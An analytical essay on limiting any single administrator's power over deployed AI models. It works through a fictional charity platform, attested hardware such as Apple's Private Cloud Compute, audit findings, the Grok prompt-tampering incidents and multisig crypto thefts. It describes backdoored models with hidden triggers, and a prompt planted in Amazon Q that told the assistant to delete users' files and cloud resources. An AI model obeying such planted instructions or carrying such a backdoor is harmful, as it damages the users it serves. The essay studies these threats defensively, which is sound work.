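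*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines cryptography or blockchains with AI, concludes that even people who have a model's weights have no generally effective way to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training. This conclusion is a judgement about the field rather than an experimental result, and it does not rule out methods that catch particular kinds of backdoor. It is still a strong reason not to treat a waiting period as a security inspection.

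Charities would mostly have to test by asking questions. Suppose a new version gives harmful advice on one question in a thousand, at random, and a charity tries 300 (both figures are invented). The charity's chance of seeing at least one bad answer is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. It would need roughly 3,000 questions for a 95 per cent chance. Charities could ask that many between them if they shared their results. But if an attacker had trained the model to misbehave only when a tenant mentions a certain landlord, questions about other landlords would never reveal it.

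A delay is much better at catching faults that show up in ordinary use. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and began undoing it within days. So a week-long public preview would probably have exposed the problem before it reached most users, if enough people had tried the preview.

The log is useful even when testing finds nothing. If every server loads only logged versions, an attacker can't give one charity a poisoned model without putting its hash on the public record. Others can question an unexplained entry, and it stays there as evidence. Investigators who later obtain the file can identify which version gave the bad advice and when it went live.

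Customers of a closed model are in a weaker position than Fennick's charities. They can't inspect the weights, and another company's model will behave differently, so they would have to test everything again if they switched. Getting the same model through a cloud service such as Bedrock helps only until the developer delivers the new version there too.

AI companies can let customers who object to a change keep the old version more easily than blockchain projects can. Everyone who uses an exchange contract shares one program, so an upgrade binds them all. With some extra GPUs, Fennick can run two versions side by side and let a charity that objects stay on the old one for, say, six months. If Fennick also published the weights from its extra training, the charity could pay another company to run the old version after that.

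## The case for removing administrator access with attested hardware

Joint signatures and public waiting periods both fail at Fennick because its platform administrator can start a server that doesn't enforce them. Supporters of attested hardware want to remove that ability altogether so that nobody can abuse it. They would build servers that give the operator no means of access, and have each user's device verify this before it sends any data.

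This argument underlies Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the design in 2024, begins with the access engineers need to repair a broken cloud service. They log in with broad access, and the company can hardly limit how they use it. An engineer backing up a failing server may accidentally copy customers' data, and ransomware gangs steal administrators' logins to get the same access.

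Removing administrator access helps most against coercion and stolen logins. An engineer who has no access to a server can't let a blackmailer in, and a thief can't get in with her password. It helps much less against mistakes, because the server will run a badly trained model just as securely as a good one.

### One request, step by step

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, designed to keep out even the person who runs the machine. AMD and Intel sell processors that encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a physical one), so that the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, can't read its contents. The hardware can also sign a statement about which code it is running, which is called attestation.

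A request to PCC goes through six steps:

1. *Measured boot.* As the server starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it.
2. *Attestation.* The hardware signs the resulting measurement and vouches for a public encryption key. The private half can't leave the Secure Enclave, a security processor inside Apple's chips.
3. *Comparison.* The phone receives a short list of available servers. It compares each server's measurement with a public transparency log of Apple's releases and rejects any server that doesn't match.
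4. *Release of the key.* The phone encrypts the request with a key of its own, then encrypts that key so that only the accepted servers can recover it.
5. *Delivery.* A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. Apple's load balancers, which share out the work, pass the request on but can't decrypt it.
6. *Answer.* A server recovers the key, runs the model, replies and deletes the data.

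The measurement in the first step has to be hard to fake, so chips commonly keep it in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. If the register holds R and the next piece of software has the hash m, the new value is H(R ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values. Changing any piece of software, or the order in which the pieces load, changes the final value. A malicious program can't escape detection by misreporting its own hash, because the piece before it has already recorded the true one.

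### What Apple left out of its servers

Servers in Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) have no remote shell (a way to type commands on a distant machine), no debugging tools and no general-purpose logging. Staff see only the metrics and log entries that Apple approved in advance. The servers run only programs on a list that Apple has signed, and nobody can add to the list while a server is running.

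Apple gives the model files the same integrity protection as the code. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's commentary that called the design "far better than many other existing designs", mentions an attack that the firm's researchers had built, which swaps a model's weights as the server loads them. A measurement of the serving code alone could miss such a swap, so the model files need protection too. At Fennick, an administrator can send an adapter to a running server, but on a server like Apple's she would first have to get it into an approved release.

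Apple also plans for attackers who can open a server. It takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacture, seals each machine with a tamper switch, and checks the machines again on arrival while an outside observer watches. It also tries to make a single captured server nearly useless for spying on a chosen person. To use invented figures, if PCC had 10,000 servers and each request were readable by 50 of them chosen at random, one captured server could read 0.5 per cent of requests. The attacker couldn't raise that share for one victim by steering requests, because the load balancer isn't given the user's identity.

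In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists precautions against the data centres' operator. Apple keeps its own append-only record of every machine in the fleet. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, attestation must rest on at least two independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) read these precautions as a sign of Apple's deep distrust of the infrastructure it rents. Anthropic and its critics argued over whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders, but Apple's design treats them as possible attackers either way.

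But the extension began as a preview, and Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so a user whose request went to Google's machines in June may not have had all of them.

### Google's version and its central gatekeeper

Google promises much the same for its Private AI Compute, which serves Gemini models to phones. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), staff cannot access user data even in "break glass" emergencies, and nobody can open a shell on the servers.

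The phone's check is weaker than an iPhone's. The phone has a fixed public key, and Google's internal systems decide which servers may use the matching private key. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) describe how this works in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. Google hired their employer, the security firm NCC Group, to review the system. A server sends its attestation to Borg Prime, the program that coordinates all tasks on Google's network. If the attestation is in order, Borg Prime issues a token, and a separate key store decrypts requests only for a server that has one. The phone has to trust Borg Prime to check attestations and issue tokens correctly.

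After 100 person-days, Anderson and colleagues concluded that users get strong protection against malicious insiders, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data. For example, Google could make Borg Prime issue tokens to an altered server that sends copies of the data elsewhere. The reviewers considered this power unavoidable, because a chip has to see data to process it and Google designs the chips. Methods that compute on encrypted data can handle some simple tasks, but running an AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

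Google claims protection against "any single or coordinated insider access". The reviewers credit Google with procedures that stop a *single* insider from subverting Borg Prime, the key store or the chips, but their conclusion doesn't settle whether a few colleagues working together could do it.

The review is also better evidence about the design than about the running service. The reviewers found the lists of permitted administrator commands reasonable. A looser list applies during repairs, but according to Google, a server can enter repair mode only after a fresh installation and can't reach user data while in it. The reviewers didn't examine how Google enforces any of this, and the AMD-based platform under the system was outside their scope. They checked that crashing programs leave no copy of their memory behind by watching over a shared screen as a Google employee crashed three programs.

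In November 2025 Google was publishing hashes of its server programs, and outside inspection of the attestations was still only a plan.

### Meta's version and the gaps its reviewers found

Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The WhatsApp app checks the server's attestation itself. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log of approved software, so Meta doesn't keep the record of its own releases. The log also includes hashes of the prompts that Meta gives the model.

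Trail of Bits audited the system before its launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity, according to the report's summary page, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the issues. In each case the app would have accepted a compromised server as genuine.

| Gap | What an attacker could do | Meta's fix |
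|---|---|---|
| The server loaded settings files after the measurement | An insider at Meta could use a setting to load malicious code at start-up | Strict checks on what the settings may contain |
| The measurement left out the tables that describe the hardware | Whoever controlled the hypervisor could invent a device that reads and writes protected memory | A start-up program that verifies the tables |
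| The system believed the processor firmware's own claim about its security patches | Someone running old, flawed firmware could claim it was current | A check against a certificate signed by AMD |
| Attestations had no timestamp or random number from the user's app | Someone who broke in once could reuse the old attestation on a fake server indefinitely | A fresh random number from each connection |

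By launch Meta had fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and explained why it left eight minor ones. Trail of Bits attributed the issues to how Meta had used the hardware, not to the hardware approach itself, and expects other companies to repeat them. This is a mixed result for supporters. Meta had a large budget and a strong interest in getting it right, yet an insider could still have used a settings file to get malicious code past the attestation. A small company that skipped such an audit would probably have similar flaws.

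NCC Group reviewed the same service and made 21 findings. One was that an attacker could have kept using an old version of the server software, with known flaws, indefinitely. Meta fixed this too. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) also explain that users must still trust Meta to hide nothing malicious in its closed-source components, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or with Fastly, which runs the relay.

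### Weight enclaves

The Apple, Google and Meta services protect users' messages. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes using similar hardware to protect a developer's most capable models, including from the developer's own employees. Every system that handles the weights of such a model would sit in a *weight enclave*, an isolated section of a network that is itself disconnected from the outside.

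An engineer investigating a misbehaving model today typically opens a session on the machine and types commands one at a time, checking each result before typing the next. The draft forbids this kind of interactive coding inside an enclave, where only tested and signed code may run. An engineer with a valid login could use the approved tools but couldn't write a new one on the spot. Quick experiments, including those that AI models write and run themselves, would take place in confined machines outside the enclave.

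Approving each operation separately isn't enough, because operations that are harmless alone can do harm in combination. For example, one approved operation might copy numbers from one part of a chip's memory to another, and a second might send out the contents of the results area. If the first copies the weights into the results area, the second exports them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest using firmware that accepts operations only in an approved sequence, or merging operations into larger blocks and verifying those. They say it is an open question whether either approach would work for ordinary training and research.

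The draft also calls for AI chips that block the host computer from accessing protected memory, even when the host's administrator has full rights. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short of this because their memory isolation depends on a trusted execution environment in the host's main processor. New chip features take years, so the draft tells developers to press manufacturers for them now.

Fennick could ban interactive sessions on its production servers immediately, without buying anything. But its platform administrator would enforce the ban, and she is the main person it would restrict.

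### Who is still trusted

Users must still trust, first of all, the person or team that approves releases. Apple's devices trust whatever PCC software Apple has approved, so an attested server will run a malicious release if Apple approves it. Apple also writes the phone software that checks the server, so it could in principle change both the release and the check. Fennick's charities would be worse off because they use a web page that Fennick supplies, and ordinary browsers don't check attestations.

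Users must also trust the chip makers. The WhatsApp app has AMD's root public key built in, and checks that an attestation's chain of signatures leads back to that key. Anyone who obtained the matching private key could make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one. Apple defends against this by requiring two independent vendors, so an attacker would have to compromise both.

Whoever can edit the policy for releasing keys also holds an administrator key. In many systems, a service gives secrets to any server whose attestation satisfies a written policy, so a bad policy can undermine the protection the hardware provides. NCC Group (2025) reviewed Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product for sensitive work, and found that if a customer's policy left out one check, a debug version of the system could obtain the same access rights as the production version. An attacker would not need to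 break any chip.

People with physical access to the machines are the hardest to exclude. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models for this hardware leave out physical attacks. This is a problem because the hardware is supposed to keep out the operator, who has that access.

A server's main memory is usually on separate chips from the processor, so someone who opens the case can reach the wires between them. Trail of Bits refers to recently published physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's protected environments. If such an attack yields the key that signs attestations, the attacker can make a fake server elsewhere look genuine.

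Manufacturers respond that they excluded such attacks and never promised to stop an attacker who has tools and physical access to the machine. On those terms, a researcher who succeeds has confirmed a limit the manufacturer had already declared, and the manufacturer has no obligation to fix it. Smart-contract auditors treat an owner's power to take all the money in much the same way.

Bakos Lang and colleagues were fairly unconcerned about one type of physical attack on Meta's servers, in which the attacker disturbs a chip until it makes a useful error, because it takes physical access, custom tools, unusual expertise, time and perhaps some luck. But they assumed that the system would check device identities and accept only machines that Meta owns. Such a check stops a stranger who buys the same processor and attacks it at home, but not a technician in Meta's data centre, because the system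 would accept the machines there.

This is close to Oliver Habryka's worry about cloud executives with unlimited physical access, and the hardware now on sale doesn't resolve it. Apple's inspections and its scattering of requests help by making an attack on a specific person harder to carry out and easier to notice. Attested hardware would give Fennick a large gain in protection against its own platform administrator, who can currently swap the model from home, but a much smaller one against the cloud company that owns the racks.

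### Why updates are the hard part

Suppose Fennick moves to attested servers, and the charities' software accepts only the measurement of the current version. Fennick then retrains its model to cover a new tenancy law. The new version has a different measurement, so the charities' software rejects it until somebody adds the new value to the accepted list. That person can decide what every charity's assistant runs. If the platform administrator can edit the list alone, the answer to the test for unilateral power is still one, as it was before Fennick bought the hardware.

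Fennick would also be tempted to leave things like its system prompt out of the measurement. It might change the prompt twice a week, and each change would require approving a new measurement. But if the prompt isn't measured, anyone who can write to the prompt file can change the assistant's behaviour while every attestation still passes. The WhatsApp settings files had the same weakness.

Whoever approves versions has to withdraw them as well, or an administrator could go back to an old one with a known hole.

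Apple approves every release itself, but a release must appear in the public log before phones will use it, and nobody can remove the entry unnoticed. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, or until the relevant updates are available if that is sooner. A phone may therefore send data to a version that no outside researcher has yet been able to examine. The log would help to prove afterwards that Apple had approved a bad release, but users get no exit window.

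### Putting approval under a smart contract

Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), who work at the blockchain project Phala Network, describe in *Dstack* a system that takes the approval of new versions away from the operator. They treat an application's own developers and administrators as possible attackers.

The system depends on a key service that runs in trusted execution environments and derives each application's secret keys from one root key. A server that gets no keys can't read the application's stored data. Each application has a smart contract that lists the hashes of its approved versions. An upgrade under joint approval takes seven steps:

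1. The developers publish the new version and submit its hash to the application's contract.
2. The contract asks for signatures from named key holders, who might be developers, security auditors and representatives of the users.
3. The blockchain records each signature publicly.
4. When enough holders have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list.
5. A second contract, which governs the key service for all applications, updates its own records to match.
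6. The key service, which follows the second contract, begins to release the application's keys to servers that attest to the new version.
7. Those servers run the new version with full access to the data.

Under this system, Fennick's platform administrator could still run any program on her own machines, including the model if she had a copy of the weights. But an unapproved server would not get any keys, including the one it needs to prove that it is Fennick's website. The blockchain, which she doesn't control, would enforce the approval rule. The contract could also contain a timelock, which would give the charities a waiting period that Fennick couldn't skip by starting another server.

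*Dstack* ties the website's certificate to the approved software so that people with ordinary browsers benefit too. The weak point is the domain name, because someone who controls the settings for Fennick's web address could point it at a different server and try to get a new certificate. Zhou and colleagues restrict which authorities may issue certificates and watch the public logs for unexpected ones, but acknowledge that they can't prevent every attack of this kind.

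The key service is an attractive target. In the simpler version, every machine holds the whole root key, so one compromised machine exposes the secrets of every application. The other version splits the root key, so an attacker must compromise several machines to learn it. Splitting the key wouldn't help if an attacker could forge attestations, because honest machines would then give an application's keys to a fake server. Zhou and colleagues accept that the hardware can fail, and they provide for replacing the keys afterwards. But someone has to notice the break-in first, and they largely leave detection out of the paper's scope.

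The contract that governs the key service is more powerful than any single application's contract, because it determines which applications get keys. In the paper's design, changes to the key service require multi-signature approval. If Fennick adopted the system, its charities would therefore have two sets of key holders to look up, one that approves Fennick's releases and one that governs the key service those releases depend on.

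## How single administrators have failed

Joint approval, waiting periods and attested hardware all cost money and slow down repairs. People who would trust administrators and people who would restrict them disagree first about whether the misuse or loss of a single trusted key is common and costly enough to justify these safeguards. Suppose the safeguards would cost Fennick £20,000 a year, and a swapped model would cost it £500,000 in compensation and lost customers (invented figures). The safeguards pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of a swap by more than 4 percentage points. Estimating the real risk means looking at what administrators have done, and the best-documented cases come from one company.

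### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok, a chatbot that answers users in public on the social network X. In February 2025 several users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open for anyone to read. It told Grok to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports the explanation from Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder. An employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the line once users had pointed it out. Babuschkin said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that "the system is working as it should".

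Babuschkin was partly right, because the open prompt let users find the change quickly. But one employee had been able to alter Grok's instructions alone, and nothing in Babuschkin's account suggests that anyone inside xAI noticed before the users did.

In the second case, on 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, one person had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another had asked about a baseball player's salary. The broadcaster CNBC tested Grok and got similar replies.

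In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's existing code review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI had reversed the change by the time it posted the statement on Thursday 15 May.

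xAI did not disclose who made the change, why, how it got past the review, or what happened to the person. VentureBeat thought a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment were all possible. Grok itself blamed "some rogue employee" when a user asked, but a chatbot's reply about its own company is not evidence. The statement doesn't even say that the culprit worked at xAI. The promised check on employees suggests it, but a thief with an employee's login would fit the published facts too.

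The extent of the change is also unclear. xAI blamed the same change when Grok later cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. An instruction about one political topic wouldn't obviously cause that. The change may have been broader than xAI had said, or xAI may have used it as a convenient explanation for an unrelated fault.

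The May case is weak evidence against code review itself, because xAI's review could evidently be bypassed. Fennick's platform administrator can also bypass review.

### The failure of July 2025

Less than two months later Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI described an error, not an unauthorised change. According to its account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code that feeds into the bot went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. xAI's staff tested the instructions by removing or varying parts of them, and singled out three lines, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The lines made Grok echo the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

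There were rival explanations for Grok's antisemitic posts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points out that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had changed its published prompt to tell Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That looks like an ordinary, authorised edit, though Fortune (2025) found it unclear whether Musk was driving such changes. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison first suspected the published lines, then added xAI's account when it appeared. He also passed on an objection from another developer, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt alone could explain the posts, because a few lines of instructions don't push other companies' models into Nazism. Musk complained on 12 July that "too much garbage" was coming in from the underlying model, in a post quoted in *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's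 antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (Maginative, 2025).

Even after xAI published its own investigation of this very public failure, outsiders couldn't tell how much to blame on the prompt, the code or the weights. I would rely mostly on xAI's account of the trigger, since only its staff could run the tests, and treat Bicking's point as a reason why the trigger did so much harm. But xAI was explaining its own failure, and nobody outside the company could repeat the work.

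### What became of xAI's promises

xAI did create the public repository. xAI's GitHub page describes its contents as prompts for the Grok assistant and for the bot on X. In November 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with releasing its prompts regularly, as Anthropic did for Claude's website and apps, and found no such transparency at six other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

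A published prompt is useful only if it is the one in use. Willison found that the line about political correctness, which xAI blamed for the July failure, did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts, so outsiders checking the repository would have missed it. He said that xAI updated the repository by hand, and urged it to publish each new prompt there automatically.

Whether xAI kept publishing its prompts afterwards is less clear. In a 2026 post, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI laboratory that publishes the system prompts of its user-facing chat. That is hard to reconcile with xAI's promise, though he may have left xAI out for some other reason. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also credits Anthropic for its published prompts and lists no progress highlights for xAI. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return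 the institute's survey. None of this proves that publication stopped. A fair judgment is that xAI formally kept its promise but failed to keep it in substance in the one case anybody could test.

The July failure also tested the other two promises, the check on prompt edits and the monitoring, and neither prevented it. A check on prompt edits does nothing if a code update can pull in old prompt text by another path, which is what xAI described. xAI didn't say whether anyone had reviewed that update. It said the update was live for 16 hours, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. Its staff had seen the bad replies that morning, so at least three hours passed before xAI switched the bot off. The monitoring had also failed to stop the bot overnight. The monitoring team may have existed but been slow, or it may have lacked the authority to switch the bot off.

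### Changes that the owner wanted

Some changes that users would object to involve no failure by an administrator. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". According to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates". A two-person rule would probably not have prevented this, since Musk could easily have found a second person to approve it.

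Published prompts make it easier for outsiders to check what an owner has changed. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper's reporters took the prompts xAI had used at different times, applied them to Grok through its programming interface, and asked the recreated versions 41 political questions. They concluded that xAI had shifted the public bot's answers to the right. This kind of check is about as reliable as the archive of prompts it uses.

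### Sabotage and stolen tokens

The best-known accusation of deliberate sabotage comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said its commercial products were unaffected and called online claims of damage to 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars greatly exaggerated. The following month Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and accusing him of tampering with code. These remain ByteDance's claims. If they are true, the case shows that even someone quite junior can sabotage training, because researchers have access to the training code they use. It doesn't show an insider changing a model that customers were using.

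The older evidence on stolen credentials shows opportunities for theft. In December 2023 the firm Lasso Security reported that it had searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for access tokens left there by accident. It found 1,681 that still worked. Of these, 655 carried write permission, including 77 for organisations' accounts, and the researchers could have used them to alter widely used models such as Meta's Llama 2. Anyone could have run the same search. Lasso reported exposed tokens rather than an attack, so its finding doesn't show how often people took them.

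In July 2025, an attacker used a GitHub token with excessive permissions in AWS's build system to insert a prompt into Amazon Q, a coding assistant that developers install in their editors. The prompt, which AWS shipped in an official release, instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS later said that an error in the attacker's code had stopped it from running and that no customer's resources were affected. The attacker changed software on customers' machines, not the model or its servers, but the method would work just as well against a start-up script like Fennick's.

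### The cases by failure and by target

| Case | Failure | What changed | Who noticed, or how it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Mistaken, by xAI's account | Prompt | Users who read the prompt |
| Grok, May 2025 | Undisclosed: malicious, mistaken or impersonated | Prompt | Users who got odd replies |
| Grok, July 2025 | Mistaken, by xAI's account | Code that restored old prompt lines | Users, and xAI's staff |
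| ByteDance, 2024 | Malicious, as alleged | Training code | Online rumours, then a company statement |
| Exposed write tokens, 2023 | Impersonation possible, none reported | Nothing; weights were at risk | Security researchers |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Impersonated | Prompt, shipped inside code | Outsiders, after the release |

No case in the table involves coercion, but this is weak evidence that coercion is rare, since both the person who gives in to a threat and the person who made it have strong reasons to keep quiet. The table also has no case of a single administrator replacing the weights of a model in service. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users changed the weights, but OpenAI had tested and approved it, so it belongs with the failures of groups.

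More of these failures were mistakes or unexplained changes than proven malice. A colleague who had to approve the February edit would probably have asked why Grok should ignore criticism of its owner, which would have taken a few minutes. Fennick therefore has reason to want a second approver even if it doesn't suspect its platform administrator of anything.

### What the record cannot show

All of these are cases that somebody disclosed or that users caught. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how well companies protect their weights, because they rarely publish anything about it, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. Researchers who examined 30 AI agents found published security incidents or concerns for only five, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The other 25 may have had none,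 or their developers may not have published them.

Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of administrators or of the changes they make, and nobody has made one. Suppose companies disclosed three failures in a year. If those were all the failures, and 3,000 people held such powers, the yearly chance per person would be one in 1,000. If companies disclosed only one failure in ten, and 300 people held the powers, the chance would be one in ten. For Fennick, with two people who can each act alone, the yearly risk would be about 0.2 per cent on the first assumption and 19 per cent on the second. Fennick can't tell from the public record whether its risk is above or below the 4 per cent at which its safeguards pay for themselves.

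Three of the six cases come from xAI. Its controls may be worse than other companies', but its failures are also easier to notice, because Grok replies in public, where thousands of people can compare answers, and for a time anyone could read its prompt. A company whose assistant talks to customers in private could have the same failures with fewer of them becoming public.

The costs are no better documented. The only sums attached to any of these cases are the online claims of tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance disputed, and the 8 million yuan it was reportedly suing for. Neither is a measured loss. No known case of a lone key holder altering a deployed model has led to a large, proven loss for users. People who favour trusting administrators can fairly cite this against spending heavily on attested hardware because of past incidents alone, but it is a weak argument against adding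 a second reviewer, who costs little.

It also depends on the damage being visible. When Grok answered a question about HBO by talking about South Africa, anyone could see that something was wrong. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its prompt, which is in plain English, unlike its weights. SpaceX, which now owns Grok, warns in its *S-1/A*, a 2026 filing for investors, that flaws in models, prompts and data "may not be easily detectable". Such warnings are routine, but this one is plainly true of a careful change to weights. If someone retrained Fennick's model to give slightly worse advice to one landlord's tenants, each charity would see only a few plausible answers and a few lost cases, and the change would never appear in a table like the one above.

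## Whether several approvers are really independent

A colleague asked to approve the February change to Grok's prompt would probably have questioned it, which is the usual argument for a second approver. The second dispute is over how much that approver helps against a deliberate attacker. A second signature makes an attack much harder if getting past one approver doesn't make it easier to get past the other, but it adds little if the same trick works on both. The best evidence comes from two cryptocurrency thefts in which the approvers' signatures were valid.

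### The Drift theft

Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain where customers trade and borrow against their deposits. A "Security Council" of five people held administrator powers over it, and any two of them could use those powers. The blockchain security firm BlockSec reports in its analysis *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) that there was no timelock, so whatever two members approved could take effect at once.

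On 1 April 2026 attackers used two members' approvals to transfer those powers to themselves. They then made the exchange accept a nearly worthless token as valuable collateral, lifted the withdrawal limits, and withdrew about $285 million in real assets in roughly 12 minutes. Drift's programs worked as designed throughout. Several firms had audited them, but the audits did not cover how Drift managed its administrator keys, as c4lvin (2026) points out in *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit*.

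BlockSec concludes that the attackers misled two council members about what the transactions they were signing would do. The attackers don't seem to have stolen any signing keys. A signature on Solana normally expires within a minute or two if unused, but the attackers relied on a feature, intended for purposes such as offline signing, that keeps a signature valid until somebody cancels it. This let them collect approvals in advance and decide when to submit them. They submitted them about a minute after Drift's staff had made a routine test withdrawal.

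The attackers had begun preparing in autumn 2025. *Drift Protocol* (2026), a report by Nexus Mutual, which provides cover against crypto losses, describes how they posed as a trading firm and met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries. They deposited more than $1 million of their own money on the exchange, and later got malicious software onto at least two contributors' devices. It is still unclear how much the final deception depended on that software and how much on personal trust. Nexus Mutual calls the event a key compromise, while BlockSec says the keys were safe and the approval process failed. Drift's early statement, as reported in Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack*, fits BlockSec's account better, because Drift found no evidence of stolen seed phrases (the backup words from which a key can be rebuilt).

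### Where the accounts differ

The sources agree on the main events of the last ten days:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Accounts for long-lasting approvals appear on the blockchain, two of them linked to council members |
| 27 March | Drift moves to a new council because a member has changed |
| 30 March | Another such account appears, linked to a member of the new council |
| 1 April | The attackers use their approvals |

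The signatures used on 1 April were at most five days old, because the move to a new council had voided the earlier ones, according to BlockSec. Nexus Mutual's statement that the attackers obtained them "months before deploying them" therefore can't be right. In its own chronology, Nexus Mutual dates the signing to March. The "months" probably refers to the conferences and the false identities.

The accounts also differ on whether Drift had a timelock before 27 March, though the new council certainly had none. Nexus Mutual says Drift removed one that day. *Inside the Drift Exploit* (Choudhury, 2026) says the move ended a delay of "typically 24 to 72 hours", which sounds more like an industry range than Drift's actual setting. Drift's timeline, as Protos gives it, mentions the new council but no earlier delay.

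Drift first estimated the loss at about $280 million, and BlockSec counted $285.3 million in the account that received the withdrawals. Drift's *recovery plan for affected users* (2026) later put total losses at $295.4 million. Drift valued customers' balances at prices from just before the attack, which may explain part of the difference.

No full forensic report appears to be public. The closest is an update of 3 June, in which Drift (2026) said the security firm Mandiant had "conclusively" attributed the theft to UNC6862, a North Korean group. Earlier accounts, including Nexus Mutual's, named a different North Korean group, UNC4736. The update doesn't explain what the two signers saw on their screens or why they agreed to sign, which would matter most to anyone designing an approval rule.

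### Would a third signature have saved Drift?

Nexus Mutual lists six controls, including a 3-of-5 signature threshold, and claims that any one of them would have changed the outcome. That is too confident about the threshold. A third signature would have required deceiving another person, but how hard that would have been depends on why the first two signed.

Suppose the attackers approach all five members, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of being fooled (an invented figure). The chance that at least two are fooled is about 47 per cent, and the chance that at least three are is about 16 per cent, so requiring three signatures instead of two is well worth it. But if the deception is good enough to fool each member 80 per cent of the time, those chances rise to about 99 and 94 per cent, and requiring a third signature adds little protection.

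The events of late March suggest that Drift was nearer the second case. Blockaid's *$285M Gone* (2026), an analysis by a firm that sells transaction checks, reports that four of the five members of the new council had not been on the old one. The attackers had lost their approvals and needed at least one from a new member, yet they had two again within three days. That is less surprising if the members shared a weakness, such as the way Drift sent them things to sign, than if the attackers had merely found two unusually careless people in March. BlockSec adds that signers expect unusual administrative requests while a council is changing over, so the changeover may have helped the attackers. This is only one case, and nobody has published how many members the attackers tried.

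A delay would have helped in a different way, because it doesn't depend on the signers understanding what they sign. Anybody watching the queue could have raised the alarm, including the two members who had been fooled. But somebody would have had to be watching, and there is no sign that Drift acted on the first suspicious accounts, which had been visible on a public blockchain for nine days.

### One false screen for everybody

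In February 2025 thieves took nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit, another cryptocurrency exchange. It was the largest crypto theft in history, according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million from Solana* (2026), until the larger one reported in The Hacker News' *FBI Links North Korea's TraderTraitor to Record $6.43 Billion Binance Crypto Heist* (2026).

Bybit also required several people to sign. The attackers had tampered with the web interface the signers used, so it displayed a routine transfer while they approved something else. Blockaid classes the theft as a falsified interface. The Drift attackers had to win over particular people, but at Bybit one false display could deceive every signer who relied on it, so adding more signers who used the same page would have helped little.

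The calculation for independent approvers leaves out events like this, but it is easy to extend. Let s be the yearly chance of an event that defeats every holder at once, and let P be the chance, from the earlier formula, that enough holders fail separately. The total chance of failure is

s + (1 − s) × P.

The table uses the same 1 per cent yearly chance of compromise for each holder as before, and sets s at 0.2 per cent. Both figures are invented.

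| Arrangement | Separate failures only | With a shared cause of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | About 1.2% |
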